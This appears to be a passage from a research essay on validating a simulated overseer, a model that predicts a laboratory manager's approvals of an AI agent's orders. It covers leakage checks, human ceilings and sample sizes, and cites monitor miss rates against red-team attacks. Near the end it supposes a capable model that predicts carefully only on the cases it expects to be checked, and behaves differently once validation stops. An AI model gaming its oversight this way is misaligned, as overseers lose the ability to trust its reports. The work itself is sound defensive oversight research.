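Instead of removing outcomes from a model, a tester can use orders placed after the model's release. The tester should count from the release date, not the stated knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a November 2023 meeting when the prompt said its cutoff was November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed the meeting in October. A company can also add recent news to its chatbot's standing instructions after release.

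New orders have an advantage that none of the other methods offers, which is that the laboratory can test the model it will actually use, on unaltered files:

| Method | What the laboratory tests | Outcome knowledge that may remain in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Date-limited model | A different, much weaker model | Facts from misdated training text |
| Output correction | The chosen model with altered answers | Memories that the correction misses |
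| Masking | The chosen model with altered files | Anything it can infer from the remaining details |
| Orders placed after release | The chosen model as it is | None, unless someone updates it |

Even when a test uses new orders, its search results and stored cases need the precautions above if it runs after the outcomes are known.

New cases can accumulate faster for testing a simulated overseer than for testing a forecaster, which requires waiting for each event to happen. The overseer's tester has to wait only for the manager's answer, which can arrive the same day and is more useful if it comes before the outcome. If the manager answers five questions every working day, the laboratory will have 400 answers in 16 weeks. This weakens the usual objection that new cases accumulate too slowly. Li, Wang and Ma try to make the older data usable because they consider the period after a model's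 cutoff too short for reliable conclusions about trading. Older orders are still valuable for studying rare events, because 16 weeks of new orders may not include a single bankrupt vendor.

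## How should a simulated overseer be validated?

Testing on new orders keeps their outcomes out of the model's training data, but it doesn't stop the manager from answering late or a developer from reporting only the best of forty prompts. A validation has to address all the routes of leakage together, and the protocol below is a proposal for doing this. Its steps have precedents in finance, forecasting and survey research, but nobody seems to have tried the full protocol on a simulated overseer.

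1. Write down whose answer the model has to predict, at what moment, from what information and after how much deliberation. This prevents anyone from scoring the model against hindsight answers later and calling them foresight answers.
2. Save the case file at the decision time, stamp it with the date and time, and never edit it. This keeps out later documents, and descriptions that somebody wrote after the outcome.
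3. Record the model's answer, and only then choose at random which cases go to the manager. She answers from the saved file before anyone knows the outcome. This keeps the outcome out of her answer and out of the choice of cases.
4. Enter every query in a register, including those that the manager refuses, the agent withdraws or nobody answers. This prevents cases from disappearing unnoticed because of their answer or outcome.
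5. Fit the model on earlier cases and test it on later ones, with a gap between them, and remove near-duplicates of the test cases from the decisions it can look up. This closes the leak through stored cases.
6. Check for leaks that got through anyway, especially through the language model's training data, which the laboratory can't inspect.
7. Count every version of the model that anyone tries, and use the final test set once. This stops repeated tuning from inflating the final score.
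8. Report the model's agreement with the manager beside the human ceiling and some simple baselines. A score above the ceiling is a warning that some leak remains.

The laboratory can follow every step for future orders. For last year's orders, it has only the foresight answers the manager gave at the time and can't collect more. Old orders are therefore more useful for the leakage checks than for the final score.

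### Settling the question first

For the reagent order, the written question might be "Would the laboratory manager approve this order on January 12, given the saved file and up to 30 minutes to think?" The question includes a time limit because quick and considered answers can differ. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. However, extra thought may not explain the gap, because plans also differ from single commands.

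Quick approvals can also be poor evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. Yan had asked participants beforehand how they would want an assistant to handle the same actions, and compared their answers with what happened later. A laboratory could try to predict either the manager's standing preference or her answer on the day, but it has to choose before it sees which one the model matches better, because choosing afterwards is another way of tuning on the test.

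The manager also needs to be able to say that the file doesn't contain enough information to decide. Yao and colleagues had three people judge refund requests and similar cases, and let them answer "insufficient information" as well as "approve" or "deny". Without that option, the manager would have to guess, and the model would be judged against her guess. If she asks for more information where the model predicted "approve", the laboratory should count a disagreement, because the agent would have gone ahead.

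The laboratory must also name the quantity it will report, which for a simulated overseer should be agreement on individual queries. As with Rillo's simulated consumers, a good average can hide poor predictions of individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* compares real and simulated participants in 12 behavioral experiments. In one, a change of framing shifted real answers by 0.76 standard deviations and simulated answers by 0.94, but among people who saw the same version, the correlation between real and simulated answers was only 0.003. Similarly, if a model and the manager each approve 80% of orders, they could agree on as few as 60%.

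### Getting the manager's answer in time

In one possible procedure, the agent submits the order at 10:00 on January 12, and the software saves the file. A minute later the model answers "approve", and the software stores that answer where the developer can't change it. The software draws a random number only after storing the answer. If the draw selects this order, the manager receives the file that evening and has three days to reply. Meanwhile the agent acts on the model's answer, and nobody tells the manager what that answer was.

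The saved file shouldn't contain an earlier verdict from the model itself, unless the manager would have seen it too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests how an earlier score left in the text affects language models that grade other models' work. It tried remedies in one case, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the score's influence. Removing the verdict is therefore safer than relying on either remedy.

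The number of questions per day also needs a limit. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A manager who works through a long queue may answer differently than she would if she got one question a day, in which case the test would measure how well the model predicts her answers when she is tired.

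### Looking for leaks that got through

The first check is to give the model only the vendor's name and the date and ask what happened, as in the test of lookahead propensity. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) goes further by building a currency portfolio entirely from the model's recall of past returns and using it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. A laboratory could build a similar benchmark from old orders by marking "approve" where the model recalls a good outcome and "refuse" where it recalls a bad one.

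Suppose the real manager's foresight answers match this list on 60% of orders and the simulated manager's match it on 75%. The simulated answers then lean further toward the recalled outcomes than hers did. Orders from after the model's knowledge cutoff can again help show whether this is simply because the simulation judges vendors better.

A related check tests whether the model has seen the documents themselves. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress and asked it to write the rest. It completed 344 of them exactly, and 330 when they told it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction. For 10,000 financial headlines, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact matches from 60 to 73. If a model can complete a long passage from a private purchasing file word for word, the file was probably in its training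 data. If it can't, the file may still have been there, because a model can learn from a text without memorizing it.

#### False outcomes

The laboratory can also change the file and see whether the answer changes. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with five trading systems based on GPT-4o, removing or altering events, replacing price histories and changing financial indicators. Between 69% and 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same, which the researchers took as proof that the systems were mostly reciting what they had memorized. That conclusion is too strong without knowing how many predictions should have changed, because an investor might reasonably hold a share whether one indicator is high or low.

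For a simulated overseer, two kinds of edits avoid this difficulty:

| Edit to the January file | What a faithful model should do |
|---|---|
| Add an April email saying that the vendor went bankrupt, or one saying that it delivered | Give the same answer in both versions, because the manager had neither email |
| Change "payment in advance" to "payment on delivery" | Change its answer wherever the manager would |

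The manager can answer some of the files with changed payment terms herself, since they contain no outcome. The laboratory then knows how often the model's answer should have changed.

The false emails measure how strongly the model would use a leak, not whether the original file contains one. The same is true of false precedents like those Yao and colleagues used. If false precedents strongly affect the laboratory's own model, the laboratory should search its stored decisions more thoroughly for duplicates.

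#### Before and after the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues also compared the trading systems on two periods, one before and one after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, when the market rose by nearly the same amount (13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024). The systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Matching the periods was sensible, although two markets can rise by the same amount in very different ways.

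A laboratory should match its orders by price, type of vendor and payment terms. It should also compare the model's lead over a simple baseline, because the manager may have become harder to predict. If the model beats the baseline by 5 points in both periods, a drop in its raw agreement from 85% to 78% doesn't suggest leakage. But an unchanged lead doesn't rule out leakage, because knowledge of outcomes can lower the model's agreement with foresight answers.

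#### Early and late answers

None of these checks can show whether the manager's own answers contain hindsight. To test that, the laboratory can randomly choose which of the selected orders get an immediate answer and which get one after the outcome is known. If it has several managers, it can instead randomly assign each manager to answer before or after the outcome. It should compare the immediate and later answers separately for orders that went well and orders that went badly, because a rise in approvals for the first group could cancel a fall in the second.

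Suppose that, of the orders that go badly, the manager approves 60% when she answers early and 45% when she answers late. The laboratory would need about 170 such orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one order in ten goes badly, that means about 3,400 orders in total. Only a large organization could do this in a reasonable time, so smaller ones would have to rely on collecting every answer early.

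Simulated managers can't replace the real manager in this check. In the digital twin study's experiment on outcome bias, knowing how a decision turned out shifted real participants' evaluations by 0.49 standard deviations and simulated participants' by −0.02. A laboratory that ran the check on simulated managers could wrongly conclude that late answers are harmless.

### What a good score looks like

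Even with no leaks, 73% agreement could be excellent or worthless. In their study of 1,052 Americans, Park and colleagues reported enough comparisons to judge. These are the results for a large social survey:

| How the answers were predicted | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
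| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Simulation from an interview and a survey | 72.8% |
| Language model also trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulation's score of 72.8% is more informative when compared with both the human ceiling of 79.5% and the 59.3% achieved by always choosing the most common answer. The simulation covers (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or 67%, of the distance between that baseline and the ceiling. Dividing its score by the ceiling alone gives 92%, but the baseline gets 75% by the same calculation. In economic games with real money, the simulations did about as well as predicting the average choice for everybody.

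Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but they estimate that the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions still appear in the interviews. A simulated overseer's file needs a similar search for places where the manager gives her answer in passing.

It is also useful to compare a simulation of a person with a generic one, given no information about that person. Simulations built from demographic details agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73%. If a simulated manager agrees more with a generic manager than with the real one, it isn't capturing her judgment.

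A laboratory with several managers could use their real answers as a baseline for a model of one of them. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) predicted each person's choice between two sentences from the majority vote of nine others. The model should predict a manager's answers better than the majority vote of her colleagues does, because otherwise the laboratory could ask the colleagues instead.

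#### How high can an honest model score?

People answer some questions more consistently than others. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the answer, and 86% to 88% of the time on contested pairs. They were also less consistent on pairs they found harder. The laboratory therefore has to measure the human ceiling on the same mix of queries it uses to test the model. A ceiling from easy queries would be too high, so a score inflated by leakage could stay below it.

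An honest model can score above the rate at which the manager repeats herself, because it can always predict her usual answer. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) makes the equivalent point about correlations. Its raters disagreed so much about how safe streets looked that the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. A perfect predictor could still reach a correlation of √0.138, or 0.37, with those ratings.

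For yes-or-no answers, suppose the manager answers each repeated query independently of her first answer. If *c* is her average rate of agreement with herself, the best possible score *B* lies in the range

*c* ≤ *B* ≤ ½ (1 + √(2*c* − 1)).

With *c* = 80%, the range is 80% to 89%. The lower end applies if she is certain about 60% of the queries and answers the rest at random, and the upper end if she is equally unsure about all of them. A score of 84% is therefore a reason to look for leaks, though it could occur without one, while a score of 93% would be very hard to explain without a leak.

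Both the score and the ceiling are estimates, so a model can exceed the ceiling because of sampling noise alone, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) points out. With 100 repeated queries, an 80% ceiling has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

The two answers aren't independent if the manager recognizes the repeated query. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions and changed the order of their details to make recognition less likely. The laboratory can also hide repeats among other queries. The manager must answer the repeat, like the original query, before the outcome, because hindsight would otherwise lower her agreement with herself.

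#### Opening the final test set once

The laboratory should write down what counts as a pass before it opens the final test set. Before their main runs, Yao and colleagues fixed their success criteria, including the direction of the effect and the statistical tests it had to pass. For a simulated overseer, the criterion might be that the lower end of the 95% interval for agreement is above 75%. With about 500 answers, a model whose true agreement is 80% would have an 80% chance of passing.

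It helps if the developer never has the test cases. When Anthropic strengthened its automated reviewer, the safety organization Apollo Research shared one set of attacks and withheld another. On the withheld set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A laboratory could similarly ask its finance department to keep the manager's final answers from the developer.

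### How many answers it takes

The number of answers *n* needed to estimate an agreement rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

Estimating agreement near 80% with a margin of 3 points requires 683 answers. If agents consult the overseer on 0.001% of their decisions, Christiano's example rate, they would have to make about 68 million decisions to collect that many. This would take nearly two years at about one consultation a day. Asking the overseer five questions every working day would take about 27 weeks.

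Smaller samples can be useful for other purposes. Ludwig and colleagues found that 125 to 250 human labels were enough to correct the errors that a language model introduced into their statistical estimates. But when agreement is near 80%, an estimate of it has a margin of error of 5 percentage points with 250 answers and 7 with 125.

Comparisons take more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, each group needs

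*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

Distinguishing 80% agreement from 75% takes about 1,090 answers per group, so comparing a model's agreement before and after its cutoff takes about 2,180. At Christiano's rate of one answer per 100,000 decisions, collecting that many would take about 218 million decisions.

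Comparing two models takes fewer answers, because both can be tested on the same queries. Only the queries that exactly one model gets right help show which is more accurate. If the better model alone is right on 10% of queries and the other alone on 5%, about 470 answers are enough.

#### Asking about risky orders more often

Consulting the manager more often about rare requests also improves the estimate of how much the model's mistakes cost. Suppose 1% of orders are risky. The model agrees with her on 70% of these and on 80% of the rest. A wrong answer costs $5,000 on a risky order and $10 on a routine one, so mistakes cost about $17 per order on average. The laboratory can afford 700 consultations, and it weights the answers as described earlier. The 95% margins are approximately:

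| Consultations | Agreement on risky orders | Agreement on all orders | Average loss per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 risky, 693 routine | ±34 points | ±3.0 points | ±$17 |
| 200 risky, 500 routine | ±6.4 points | ±3.5 points | ±$3.20 |
| 350 risky, 350 routine | ±4.8 points | ±4.1 points | ±$2.40 |

If every order had the same chance of selection, the laboratory would learn the overall agreement rate quite precisely but almost nothing about its losses. Moving about 200 consultations to risky orders makes the estimate of the overall rate half a point less precise and the estimate of losses about five times as precise. Each risky order is then about 40 times as likely to be selected as a routine one.

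The sample also needs enough refusals. If the manager approves 97% of orders, 683 randomly selected answers will include only about 20 refusals, and the model's agreement with her on those will have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The laboratory can't select orders by her answers before she gives them, but it can oversample orders that the model predicts she will refuse. It still has to sample the predicted approvals, because they contain the refusals that the model missed.

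### Objections to the protocol

Long deliberation gives the manager time to hear how an order went. To deal with this, the laboratory can ask her for a provisional answer on the first day and a final one at the deadline, together with a note of anything relevant she has heard. If news reached her in between, the laboratory uses the provisional answer and reports how often it did so. This is better than discarding those cases, which would remove the orders that failed fastest. The method works for deliberation that lasts hours or days. There is no good solution if the target is what she would say after months of thought about a public event, or what an entire electorate would say, because nobody can keep the news from her or the voters for that long.

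Overseers also change, which the laboratory can mostly handle by continuing to sample their answers. Asking the manager the same questions again can show whether a drop in agreement comes from her or from the model. Suppose she agrees with her own answers 85% of the time after two weeks but only 75% after six months, and no outcomes became known in between. A model fitted to her answers from six months ago will probably lose accuracy even if it described her well at the time. Christiano's essay on Arbital suggests that a model can use the order of past cases to follow such trends. The model can't anticipate a sudden change of mind, though, and when a new manager takes over, the laboratory has to start collecting answers again.

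Validating the model on rare disasters is harder. If the laboratory wants 95% confidence that the model wrongly approves fewer than 1% of disastrous requests, it must test the model on 299 such requests and find no wrong approvals. If one request in a million is disastrous and the manager sees one in a hundred thousand, collecting those 299 would take about 30 trillion decisions.

The best reply is to invent disastrous requests and mix them with real ones. Anthropic's testers saw dangerous commands that existed only as text on screen, so approving one did no harm. A laboratory could plant 299 fake orders in the same way and check both the manager's answers and the model's. The result would apply only to disasters that somebody thought of. Anthropic similarly warns that the reviewer's final miss rate of 7% in its tests with deliberately hard attacks doesn't describe real traffic.

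A capable model might also recognize which cases the laboratory checks and predict carefully only on those. The protocol guards well against this for randomly selected cases, because the model commits to its answer before the draw. Christiano doubts that anyone would need a cryptographic random number generator to keep the draw unpredictable, but a laboratory could easily use one. Asking about risky orders more often doesn't weaken this protection as long as the weights are right. However, the sampling must never stop, because a model could otherwise behave differently once the validation period was over.

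Planted orders and edited files lack this protection, because they may look artificial. The laboratory can use another model to pick them out from a mix of real and planted material, then rewrite the ones it finds. That removes obvious signs, but it can't show that the simulated overseer can't detect the remaining ones, so this part of the objection can't be fully answered.

#### Questions that nobody can ask

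Some queries can never go to the manager. A query may include a colleague's medical records, which she has no right to see. It may be a request to approve a change to ten million lines of software, which is more than she could read. Or the agent may propose an audit of her expenses, and asking her would warn her. Random selection gives no information about these cases because their probability of selection is zero.

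One way to validate a simulated overseer is to test it on questions that people can answer, then trust it on the rest. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this "validate-then-simulate". They argue that agreement in one setting can't guarantee that the model will be free of systematic errors in another, even under optimistic conditions. In one study they review, which covered 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Anyone who checked only the effects that were significant in people would have trusted the models far too much.

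Measuring the model's error on one group and correcting for it on another has the same weakness. The digital twin study measured how far simulated answers to questions about American political parties differed from real ones in one sample, then applied the correction to a second sample whose members had never answered those questions. The researchers say the corrected results can't establish accuracy for the second sample.

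The laboratory can instead ask the manager a similar question. It can remove the names from the medical records, show her a hundred lines of the software, or ask about an audit of somebody else. Each answer is evidence about the original question, but the strength of that evidence depends on a judgment that no data can check. For example, she might approve an audit of a colleague but refuse one of herself.

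Ludwig and colleagues suggest asking whether any procedure, even in principle, would give a result the researcher would trust. Such a procedure exists for the medical records, since she could answer if the privacy rules were different. For the ten million lines of software, it isn't clear what "her answer" would mean. She might approve after reading one summary and refuse after reading another, and neither response would be the one the model should have predicted.

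The laboratory can at least limit its claims. If 5% of queries are impossible to ask the manager and the model agrees with her on 80% of the others, its agreement on all queries for which she has a definite answer is between 76% and 81%. That narrow range is reassuring only if the 5% matter no more than the rest, and secret, enormous or self-referential requests may well matter more. The agent can refuse such requests or pass them to someone who is allowed to decide. This reduces the harm from a wrong prediction but doesn't validate the model on those queries, and neither would a larger sample of the questions she can answer.
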